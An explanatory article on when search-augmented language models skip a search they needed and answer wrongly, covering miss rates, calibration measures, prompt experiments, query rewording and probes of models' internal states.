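# When a language model skips a search it needed and answers wrongly

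## What counts as wrongly skipping a search

A language model with access to a search engine has to decide for each question whether to use it. Sometimes it skips a search it needed and then states something false. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *AdaSearch*, from a model they had trained specifically to make this decision well. The model was asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, a novel published in 1862, and first had to judge whether it knew enough to answer. It wrote that it remembered the author, "Mrs. Wilkie Collins", and concluded that it could answer directly. It then gave that name without searching. The author is Mary Elizabeth Braddon. Wilkie Collins was a different Victorian novelist, and he was a man.

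A model's parametric knowledge is everything it can state without looking anything up. It is named after the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. An answer that relies only on this knowledge is called a closed-book answer. Parametric knowledge has gaps, especially for rare facts and events after the training data ended, and a model often fills them with fluent but false statements.

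A search happens only if the model writes a query between special markers. The software around the model then runs the query and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues writing. In Lin and colleagues' set-up, each query returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model could search up to three times.

The simplest design takes this choice away from the model and fetches documents for every question. That takes time and money, and a bad document can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Adaptive retrieval means searching only on the questions that seem to need it, and designs differ in how they identify those questions. In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had models report whether they were certain, and fetched documents only when a model reported that it was uncertain. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*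 (2026) describes several other designs. Self-RAG trains the model to include retrieval requests in its output, ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and Adaptive-RAG classifies each question as needing no search, one search or several.

### Four outcomes

To judge whether a model made the right decision about searching, you need to know whether it searched and whether its closed-book answer is correct.

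| | Model searched | Model did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer wrong | Needed search | Overconfident skip |
| Closed-book answer right | Unneeded search | Sound skip |

Lin and colleagues give a real case for every cell. The *Lady Audley's Secret* case is the overconfident skip. When asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes, the model correctly answered "Christian Louboutin" without searching, so that skip was sound. When asked which civil parish contains the Lincolnshire village of Southrey, it wrote that it lacked the knowledge, searched, and found the right answer, Bardney. It also searched for Javier Alva Orlandini's occupation after writing that it had no information about him, but that search was unneeded, because the model correctly answered "politician" when the researchers had it answer from memory.

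Each row of the table describes a particular model paired with a particular question. Earlier work often had human annotators, or a strong model, label each question once as needing a tool or not. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, object that a weaker model can fail a question that another model answers easily, so they label each question by how the model being tested performs on it. This makes scores harder to compare across models. Lin and colleagues warn that their own score only supports comparisons between models trained from the same starting point.

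Some of the literature uses "unneeded search" more loosely. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as extra searches that use resources out of proportion to the gain in correct answers. It treats this as a matter of degree that depends on the use, so a medical question can justify searches that would be excessive in a casual chat. The table uses a cruder definition, based only on whether the model would have answered correctly without searching.

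### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong closed-book. It searches on 15 of those 40 and on 10 of the other 60, and it gives its closed-book answer whenever it doesn't search. That makes 25 overconfident skips. Whether that is a high rate depends on which total you divide by.

Overconfident skips occur on 25 of the 100 questions, so a user meets the failure 25% of the time. The miss rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong closed-book on which it does not search, here 25 of 40, or 62.5%. The error rate among skips is the share of answers given without a search that are wrong, here 25 of 75, or 33%. A user can use this last rate to judge how far to trust an answer that came without a search.

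The three can give conflicting results. The table below compares the invented model with three others that have the same knowledge but search differently. The last model searches on 38 of the 40 questions it would get wrong without searching, and on 58 of the 60 it would get right.

| | Invented model | Always searches | Never searches | Skips only four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident skips, share of all questions | 25% | 0% | 40% | 2% |
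| Miss rate | 62.5% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Error rate among skips | 33% | undefined | 40% | 50% |
| Unneeded searches | 10 | 60 | 0 | 58 |

The model that always searches has a miss rate of zero but wastes 60 searches. Search-R1, an openly available search model, searched on every question in Lin and colleagues' test, including the 27.6% it could have answered without searching. The model that skips the search on only four questions has the highest error rate among skips in the table, but those skips produce only two false answers in a hundred questions.

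The share of all questions has its own weakness, because it depends on how hard the test is. If the invented model took a harder test, got 80 of 100 questions wrong closed-book, and kept its miss rate of 62.5%, it would make 50 overconfident skips instead of 25, although it would be no worse at searching when it needs to.

The names used in the literature don't make it very clear what is being measured. Ni and colleagues report "overconfidence" as a share of all questions. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "rate of under-search", which is the error rate among the steps where a model did not search. Its figure of 63% for a model called R1-Searcher therefore means that 63% of those steps were wrong, not that the model skipped 63% of the searches it needed. Some of those errors may be reasoning mistakes that no search would have fixed.

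Wu and colleagues also count steps within an answer, whereas Lin and colleagues count whole questions. The difference matters because a model can search at least once on every question and still rely on a false memory partway through an answer. Search-R1 never skipped searching on a question in Lin and colleagues' test, but Wu and colleagues found that about 34% of its steps without a search were wrong.

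Scores that merge the cells into one number can also mislead. Lin and colleagues use an F1 score, a standard way to combine two kinds of error, with "search not needed" as the thing to detect. This is twice the sound skips, divided by the sum of twice the sound skips, the overconfident skips and the unneeded searches. The invented model has 50 sound skips, so it gets 100/135, or 0.74. The model that never searches gets slightly more, 120/160 or 0.75, because the formula doesn't count needed searches. Lin and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which gives both rows of the two-by-two table equal weight. On that score the invented model gets 60% (the average of 50/60 and 15/40) and the model that never searches gets 50%.

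### Where the counts need care

Once a model has searched, researchers can't see what it would have answered without the results. They have to ask the question again with search turned off, and the answer may differ from what the model would have said the first time, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Cheng and colleagues run each question ten times without tools and count a tool as necessary if the model fails even once. Lin and colleagues also sample several answers when they label questions for training, but they set the threshold at half correct. A question that a model gets right nine times in ten therefore needs a search under Cheng's rule but not under Lin's.

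The ten-run rule is strict. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each independent run gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. A model can therefore skip a "necessary" search and still answer correctly, so Cheng and colleagues' count of necessary tools not called is not a count of false statements.

Lucky guesses also make the labels less reliable. The model's closed-book answer described Javier Alva Orlandini, who is Peruvian, as a Mexican politician. Because "politician" counts as correct, the search counts as unneeded, but the wrong nationality suggests the model may have guessed his occupation.

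Mishandling abstentions can also distort the counts. A skipped search is an overconfident skip only if the model then states a falsehood, not if it says it lacks the information. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) separate these outcomes. They gave commercial models multiple-choice questions about fresh news, with "not enough information" as one of the options. One model, Mistral Small, did not search on 152 of 191 questions. It abstained on 90 of those, answered 42 correctly and answered 20 wrongly. Counting every skipped search as a failure would give 152 failures, but only 20 were overconfident skips. Of the 62 questions the model answered without searching, it got 32% wrong. Including the abstentions in the denominator lowers that error rate to 13%.

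Pathirage and Srijomkwan's own headline score does penalise abstaining without a search, on the grounds that a model with a tool should use it. That seems fair as a judgement of usefulness. But a user who reads "not enough information" knows to look elsewhere, and a user with a false answer does not. (They ran each question only once per model, so their counts carry some noise.)

What a model says about its certainty can differ from what it does. In Ni and colleagues' design the two match, because the software acts on the model's declaration. But a model that calls the search tool itself may never say how certain it is. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, one of the rival models answered the red-soled shoe question with "Alexander McQueen" without searching or saying whether it knew, so the skip counts as overconfident based only on what the model did.

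In studies that record both a model's confidence and its action, the two match only loosely. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven models either answer alone or consult an expert, and measured their confidence separately with a prompt that offered no expert. When waiting carried no penalty, the models asked for help more often when they were less confident. But one model still asked for help on 52% of the tenth of questions where it was most confident, and another asked on only 38% of the tenth where it was least confident. Some of that reluctance may have been reasonable, since consulting could also carry a fixed penalty, and an expert isn't quite a search engine. Even so, the models' confidence did not predict their requests for help very well.

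Even the confidence figure depends on how you measure it. Cheng and colleagues point out that judging your own ability on request is a different task from solving a problem, where any such judgement is implicit. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the confidence a model stated when shown its earlier answer and a calibrated estimate of its confidence. A perfect correlation would be 1.

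### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. ECE is calculated by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those gaps, weighted by group size.

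Suppose a model gives 100 closed-book answers. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It reports 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets 22 (55%) right, a gap of 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, usually written 0.11.

A search threshold is the confidence level below which the system searches and above which it answers directly. We use 80% as an example, though the best threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how many resources searches use. At 80%, the system skips the search on the 60 answers held at 90% confidence, and 15 of them are false. If the 90% were accurate, only 6 would be false. The model's inflated confidence therefore accounts for 9 of the 15 false answers. The other 6 are expected with any threshold that lets the system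 accept answers that are 90% likely to be right.

A low ECE does not guarantee good search decisions, though. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so an underconfident model can have the same score as an overconfident one, even though the first will search unnecessarily and the second will skip searches it needs. A model can also have an ECE of zero when its confidence is useless for deciding when to search. If it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and reports 60% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold makes it search on all of the questions or on none. You et al. report a similar case, in which the calibrated confidence of Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small model from Google, was 0.516 for every question in one task.

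## How often models vouch for answers that are wrong

Searching only when a model says it is uncertain works only if the model is uncertain about the answers it gets wrong. Ni and colleagues tested this design on five models in 2024. On ordinary search-engine questions, each model labelled most of its wrong answers "certain".

The models are old now. Vicuna and LLaMA2 were small and publicly downloadable, with seven billion parameters each. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-Instruct (a version of GPT-3.5), ChatGPT as of March 2023, and GPT-4 as of November 2023. The questions came from two standard test sets. Natural Questions collects queries people typed into Google, and HotpotQA has harder questions that require combining several facts.

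Ni and colleagues told each model to answer in a few words from its internal knowledge, then to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it was not confident. For example, when asked where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, a model answered "East Side. Certain." The prompt had no option to abstain, so a model had to answer even when it had no relevant knowledge, and saying "uncertain" was its only way to signal that it needed a search.

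The table gives the results on Natural Questions. Ni and colleagues report shares of all questions, so the miss rate and the error rate are each one share divided by another. "Certain" counts as a decision not to search.

| | Wrong | Certain but wrong | Miss rate | Error rate among certain answers | Uncertain but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 73.7% | 71.0% | 96% | 73% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA2 | 70.1% | 54.9% | 78% | 66% | 1.6% |
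| GPT-Instruct | 60.0% | 44.4% | 74% | 55% | 3.5% |
| ChatGPT | 61.5% | 37.9% | 62% | 53% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | 36.7% | 72% | 45% | 4.6% |

GPT-4 was wrong on 51.0% of the questions, and on 36.7% it was wrong and described its answer as certain. It therefore described 72% of its wrong answers as certain (36.7 / 51.0). It described 81.1% of all its answers this way, so a user who trusted those answers would have been misled by 45% of them (36.7 / 81.1).

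GPT-4 was worse than ChatGPT at noticing when it didn't know an answer. It vouched for 72% of its errors, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. It still gave slightly fewer wrong answers marked "certain" because it knew more of the answers. The drop in the "certain but wrong" column from Vicuna to GPT-4 therefore doesn't show steady progress at recognizing errors.

GPT-4 made the opposite error, being uncertain but right, on 4.6% of questions, about an eighth as often as it was certain but wrong. If the software had searched whenever GPT-4 said "uncertain", it would have searched on about 19 of every 100 questions, 14 of which needed a search. It would still have let through 37 wrong answers unchecked. GPT-4 said "certain" far too often, but the label did carry some information, since GPT-4 was right on 55% of its certain answers and only 24% of its uncertain ones.

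On HotpotQA, most of the models labelled more of their answers uncertain. ChatGPT did so for 57% of its answers, and its miss rate fell to 34%. GPT-4's miss rate fell to 58%. But because the questions were much harder, the answers labelled certain were wrong even more often, 64% of the time for ChatGPT and 60% for GPT-4. Vicuna's labelling barely changed on the harder test. It labelled 94% of its answers certain, although it got 86% of the questions wrong.

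These rates are probably a little too high. Ni and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words would count as wrong. But that can't explain most of the gap. Even if a fifth of GPT-4's certain answers that were scored as wrong on Natural Questions had been right, the model would still have vouched for about two thirds of its errors.

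### Asking the model to be more careful

Ni and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. In one version, they warned the model that it would be punished for calling a wrong answer certain. In another, they responded to every answer by saying they did not think it was right and asking whether the model was still sure. They also tried to improve the answers by asking the model to explain its answer or to write a short background document before answering. These are the results for LLaMA2 on Natural Questions.

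| Prompt | Uncertain | Right | Certain but wrong | Error rate among certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17% | 30% | 55% | 66% |
| Threat of punishment | 69% | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| Challenge | 97% | 30% | 2% | 66% |
| Write a document first | 6% | 34% | 60% | 64% |
| Explain the answer | 13% | 33% | 56% | 64% |
| Threat and explanation | 51% | 26% | 29% | 59% |

The threat mostly made LLaMA2 say "certain" less often and did little to make that label more reliable. Certain but wrong answers fell from 55% of questions to 18%, but when LLaMA2 did say "certain", it was still wrong 58% of the time (last column). Accuracy also fell, from 30% to 23%, and right answers labeled "uncertain" rose from 2% of questions to 10%. Each of those right answers would trigger an unneeded search.

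After the challenge, LLaMA2 labelled 97% of its answers uncertain, and the few it still labelled certain were wrong exactly as often as before. The label is then useless for deciding when to search, because the system searches for almost every question.

Before the challenge, ChatGPT was certain and right on 33% of the Natural Questions, and afterwards on 1.4%. The share on which it was certain but wrong fell less sharply, from 38% to 10%, so 88% of the answers it still called certain were wrong. In the paper's example, the model correctly names Bill Russell as the player with the most NBA championship rings, then apologises for its mistake and says it is uncertain. Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to trust their input over their own judgement. A challenge that follows every answer, right or wrong, gives the model no information about which answers to doubt.

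Having models write a background document first raised accuracy for every model, but it also raised the share of answers that were certain but wrong for LLaMA2, GPT-Instruct and ChatGPT. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model treats the document as support for its answer, even though both come from the same parametric knowledge and the document is therefore not independent evidence. Asking for step-by-step thinking had mixed effects. On HotpotQA, it cut the share of certain but wrong answers from 46% to 40% for LLaMA2 but raised it from 56% to 61% for GPT-Instruct.

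Asking for an explanation helped GPT-4 most. Ni and colleagues tested the model on a sample of 500 Natural Questions, which were somewhat easier for it than the full set. Accuracy rose from 59% to 67%, and certain but wrong answers fell from 30% to 21% of questions. Adding the threat lowered them to 17%. Compared with the plain prompt, the combination reduced the miss rate from 74% to 50%, but it also raised uncertain but right answers from 3% to 16% of questions.

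Some of the gain in accuracy may be an artefact of the scoring. An answer counts as right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, and an explanation gives the model more chances to mention it. The threat didn't lower Vicuna's rate of certain but wrong answers, which went from 71.0% to 71.7%. Ni and colleagues left Vicuna out of their search experiments because it would hardly ever have searched.

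### When the label triggers the search

A prompt that lowers accuracy somewhat may still be worth using if it triggers searches for the right questions. Ni and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from each set, with one document per search. They compared documents from a modern retriever, which ranked a good document first for 61% of the Natural Questions, with documents chosen because they contained the answer. The table shows final accuracy on Natural Questions and the share of questions that triggered a search.

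| Prompt | LLaMA2: searched | Retrieved document | Document with the answer | GPT-4: searched | Retrieved document | Document with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15% | 41% | 46% | 14% | 62% | 68% |
| Threat | 71% | 52% | 71% | 21% | 62% | 68% |
| Explain | 9% | 42% | 45% | 21% | 69% | 76% |
| Threat and explanation | 52% | 49% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 76% |
| Always search | 100% | 53% | 77% | 100% | 70% | 87% |

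The threat cut LLaMA2's closed-book accuracy on this sample from 35% to 28%, but the searches more than made up for that, and accuracy with the modern retriever rose from 41% to 52%. That is almost as accurate as searching every time, though LLaMA2 now searched on 71% of the questions.

GPT-4's result looks better. With the explanation prompt, it scored 69% while searching on only a fifth of the questions, against 70% when it searched on all of them. Ni and colleagues present results like this as evidence that a model with a better sense of what it knows can skip most searches. I'd put less weight on this result than they do, because GPT-4 already scored 67% with that prompt and no documents, so the searches added about two points. The 70% score also came from a prompt that asked for a short answer without an explanation, so the comparison is partly between two prompts.

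The same thing happened with ChatGPT on HotpotQA. With the threat and the explanation together in the prompt, it scored 34% when it searched on 41% of the questions and 33% when it didn't search at all. It scored only 24% when it always searched.

The harm from overconfident skips is clearest when the document contains the answer, because a search is then very likely to help. GPT-4 reached 87% accuracy when it always had the document, but 76% at best when its own label determined whether it got the document. With the plain prompt, it reached only 68%.

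Skipping searches protects accuracy when the retrieved documents are bad. Ni and colleagues also used an older keyword-based retriever, whose top document was a good one for only 26% of the questions in Natural Questions. Always using it cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 47% to 23%, while using it only when ChatGPT gave its plain "uncertain" label kept accuracy at 45%. With a poor search engine, an overconfident model can therefore answer more questions correctly than a cautious one, although this reflects the search engine more than the model's judgement. These experiments supplied only one document per search, and a model that sees several may spot a bad one more easily.

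Ni and colleagues gave LLaMA2, GPT-Instruct and ChatGPT documents containing the right answer, and then the same documents with the answer replaced by the name "Tom". All the models relied heavily on both kinds of document, but less so when they had said they were certain. So a model that is confidently wrong is somewhat less likely to accept a correction from a document.

### The user's wording matters too

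A designer can test a prompt and keep the wording that works best, but can't control how users phrase their questions. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested what happens when the same question is worded differently. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to answer from.) They recorded whether the system searched, rather than asking the models whether they were certain, and counted a search as needed if the model failed without one.

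They took 500 questions from each of six test sets and had a language model or a program rewrite each one in six ways, for example as a command, in slang, or with spelling mistakes. Twelve volunteers also rewrote 100 questions from each set, giving two human versions of each. The systems ran on QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller general model. In one design, the software triggered a search when the model's word probabilities suggested it was unsure. In the other, called Search-o1, the model wrote its own search queries as it reasoned.

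Human rewrites changed the decision to search in up to 55% of cases. Randomness in how models choose their words does not fully explain this, because on one test set the decision changed about 45% of the time even with that randomness turned off. Some changes may have corrected a wrong decision, but they show that the decision depends on more than whether the model knows the answer.

Jang and colleagues found that spelling mistakes led to more overconfident skips, on as many as 9.4% of questions, particularly in the larger model. The mistakes were severe. One question about the child of a film's director became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri".

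I wouldn't conclude from this that larger models are generally worse, because there were only two models and they differed in training as well as size. Misspelling can also make a question harder to answer from memory, which would raise the share of overconfident skips even at the same miss rate. Jang and colleagues find that overconfident skips become more common on the harder test sets.

Skipped searches probably explain only part of the accuracy lost to spelling mistakes. On a test set that requires combining facts, spelling mistakes cut QwQ-32B's accuracy from 59% to 46% when it used Search-o1 and a modern retriever, but the model still searched 4.4 times per question on average, down from 4.9. For the human rewrites, Jang and colleagues trace much of the loss to the model's intermediate search queries, which strayed from the original question and missed the relevant documents. Some rewrites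 may also not have been equivalent to the originals, because the instructions allowed volunteers to leave out or add information.

### Are newer models better?

No one appears to have rerun the certain-or-uncertain prompt on models from 2026, so the miss rates in the first table apply only to older models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly close substitute in *AA-Omniscience*. They asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions without any tools, and told them to answer only if confident because abstaining was better than being wrong. Declining to answer corresponds to saying "uncertain" in the test by Ni and colleagues.

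The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This is close to a miss rate, except that the model's alternative to answering is declining rather than searching. It's somewhat lower than a true miss rate because the denominator also includes partly right answers and any questions that the model declined but would have got right.

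In the 2025 results, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, even though it had been told to abstain when unsure. Grok 4 also answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% correctly, but its rate was 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems with search tools, since a model that abstains when it lacks an answer could search for it instead, though the benchmark did not let models do this.

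The spread is wider among the current models. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of its benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon has one of 11%. By comparison, the lowest miss rate in Ni and colleagues' tests with the plain prompt was 34%, for ChatGPT on HotpotQA. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its hallucination rate works out to about 69%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrong, out of the 32% it doesn't get right.

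Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. It gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but less than a quarter as many wrong ones. Before the revision removed the questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy with a net score of 20. Those figures imply a hallucination rate of about 86%, slightly worse than GPT-5's, although GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly. Answering more questions correctly and recognising gaps in knowledge are still separate abilities, as they were for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

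*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 recent models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right, as a number instead of a yes or no. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.81, compared with 0.09 at 30% confidence. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score about 0.19.

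Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so a search threshold would tend to make it search too often on questions like these. That underconfidence is an average, so the model can still be confidently wrong on a particular question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, scored 0.367, much worse than guessing. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known books.

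Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and newer ones weren't reliably better. Only the book questions are much like the facts a person would look up, so the exact scores may not carry over to search. A model's Brier score also improves when it gets more answers right, so the score doesn't measure calibration alone.

How accurate a model's stated confidence looks can depend on how hard the questions are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was very well calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 97.9% and an accuracy of 97.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same confidence, 97.8%, but was right only 84.3% of the time. Sánchez also gave models financial questions with answers buried among irrelevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 79% of those, and Sánchez reports that the models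 stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Both tasks involve reading documents, so they test something different from closed-book recall.

Even a very capable model can greatly overestimate its chances of solving very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved 10%. This is weak evidence about factual questions, because predicting whether you can prove a theorem is harder than judging whether you remember an author's name.

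*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state a confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. A system that searched only when stated confidence was below 80% would skip the search for nearly all of those answers, and raising the threshold to 90% would change little.

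## From sensing a gap to calling the search tool

A model can skip a search it needs for two reasons. It may hold a false belief about its own knowledge, as in the *Lady Audley's Secret* case, where the model first wrote that it remembered the author. Or it may have some internal sign that it lacks the answer, but the sign doesn't trigger a search. The first problem calls for better calibration, while a developer could fix the second by connecting the existing sign to the search tool.

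Cheng and colleagues argue that the main problem is that models fail to act. They tested four small open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations. They had a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common false claims.

Cheng and colleagues counted a tool as needed if the model failed the question at least once in ten closed-book runs. They then offered each model the tool, with the randomness in its word choice turned off, and recorded whether the model called it. The last column shows the share of needed calls that each model did not make.

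| | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Needed calls not made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 24% |
| Arithmetic: Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 70% |
| Arithmetic: Llama-3.1-8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 74% |
| Arithmetic: Llama-3.2-3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 75% |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen3-8B | 69 | 146 | 108 | 494 | 68% |
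| TruthfulQA: Qwen3-4B | 103 | 153 | 189 | 372 | 60% |
| TruthfulQA: Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 130 | 122 | 467 | 57% |
| TruthfulQA: Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 164 | 104 | 491 | 74% |

On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B needed a search on 215 questions and skipped it on 146 of them. Llama-3.1-8B skipped 130 of 228.

The models searched more often when they needed to, but not by much. Qwen3-8B searched on 32% of the TruthfulQA questions where it needed a search and on 18% of the others. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40% and 34%, so whether it searched was only weakly related to whether it needed to.

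A general tendency to underuse tools doesn't explain this. Qwen3-8B missed 68% of the calls it needed on TruthfulQA but only 24% on arithmetic, where it also called the calculator on 45% of the problems it could reliably do alone.

### Reading need from the model's internal state

Cheng and colleagues examined the models' internal computations to find out where the decision goes wrong. As a model reads a question, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state in the last layer to pick the next token, which may begin a search query or a direct answer.

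A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to hidden states. This one worked as follows.

1. The researchers ran every question through the model and saved the hidden states of the last 20 tokens at every layer.
2. They labelled each question as needing the tool or not, based on the ten closed-book runs.
3. For each layer and token position, they fitted one weight to every number in the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up together with a constant, and predicts "needed" if the total is above zero.
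4. They tested the predictions on the 30% of questions they had kept out of the fitting.

They then fitted a second set of probes in the same way to predict whether the model would call the tool.

They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Accuracy would overstate how well the probes work, because a probe that predicted "not needed" for every TruthfulQA question would be right 74% of the time for Qwen3-8B.

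The call probes scored 0.4 or higher at most layers and positions for nearly every model. The need probes did about as well on arithmetic for most models. On TruthfulQA they reached 0.4 in far fewer places, mainly near the end of the question in the middle and late layers of the Llama models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the text of an arithmetic problem shows how hard it is, whereas the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether a model will know the answer.

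A probe's weights also define the direction in which moving a hidden state raises the probe's total fastest. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the need probe used only the first while the call probe used only the second. For a state of (5, −1), the probes would indicate a strong need and no call. Raising the first number to 50 would indicate a stronger need but leave the call probe's total unchanged, because the two directions are at right angles.

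Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but researchers can compare the two directions in the same way, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The need and call directions overlapped in some middle layers, most clearly for the Qwen models on arithmetic. At the last token in the late layers, where the model chooses what to write next, the similarity fell close to zero. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with similarities of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA at the last token.

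This geometry is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The models' calls also matched their needs only loosely, so probes fitted to the two labels were unlikely to share a direction. The near-zero similarity may largely reflect the mismatch already shown in the table.

Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing, for each question, the need label, the need probe's output at the final position, and the action taken by Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. In the largest group of errors, the probe's output matched the label but the model's action did not. Errors that began with a wrong probe output were much rarer. In many of the mismatches between probe and action, the probe's output was close to its maximum or minimum, so these were not just borderline cases. Cheng and colleagues call this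 mismatch a "knowing-doing gap".

### Letting the probe decide

If the model already contains a usable sign of need, software can act on it directly. Cheng and colleagues used software that forced the model to start a call when the need probe predicted that one was needed, and blocked the call when it predicted that one wasn't. They tested this on questions that weren't used to fit the probe. Mismatch is the share of all questions on which the model skipped a needed call or made an unneeded one. The last column gives the mismatch for a model that never calls the tool, which equals the share of questions in the full dataset that need a call.

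| | Model decides | Probe decides | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Arithmetic: Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| TruthfulQA: Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The probe had a lower mismatch rate than the model's own decisions in every comparison. On TruthfulQA, never searching also beat the model's own decisions, by a few points for Qwen3-8B and less than one for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's reduction from 30.5% to 19.9% is therefore less impressive, since Qwen3-8B would have got 26.3% by never searching. A low mismatch rate doesn't mean a low rate of false answers, because a model that never searches makes every possible overconfident skip. The combined rate also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making more needed searches and how much from dropping unneeded ones.

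Because the software always followed the probe's output, the mismatch that remains in the same table is the probe's error rate on new questions. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, that rate is about one in five, which fits badly with the claim that few errors begin with a wrong internal signal. A likely explanation is that the tracing appears to have covered all the questions, including those used to fit the probe, and a probe is more accurate on the questions it was fitted to.

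The diagnosis is well supported on arithmetic, since Qwen3-8B's own mismatch was more than four times the probe's. On factual questions, a good part of the problem comes from the signal itself.

### Whether a probe reads a belief

A working probe shows that a researcher can extract information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses that information or that it amounts to a belief such as "I don't know this". For example, the hidden states for a long arithmetic expression contain information about its length, and length predicts failure. A probe could use length to predict failure well even if the model never assessed its own ability.

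Cheng and colleagues tested whether the call direction affects the model's behavior by pushing the hidden state along it in cases where the model had skipped a needed call. On TruthfulQA, the push produced a search in 98% of those cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Qwen3-8B. They didn't run the same test on the need direction, because no model output directly shows whether the model registers a need. They acknowledge that the evidence from the need probe is only correlational.

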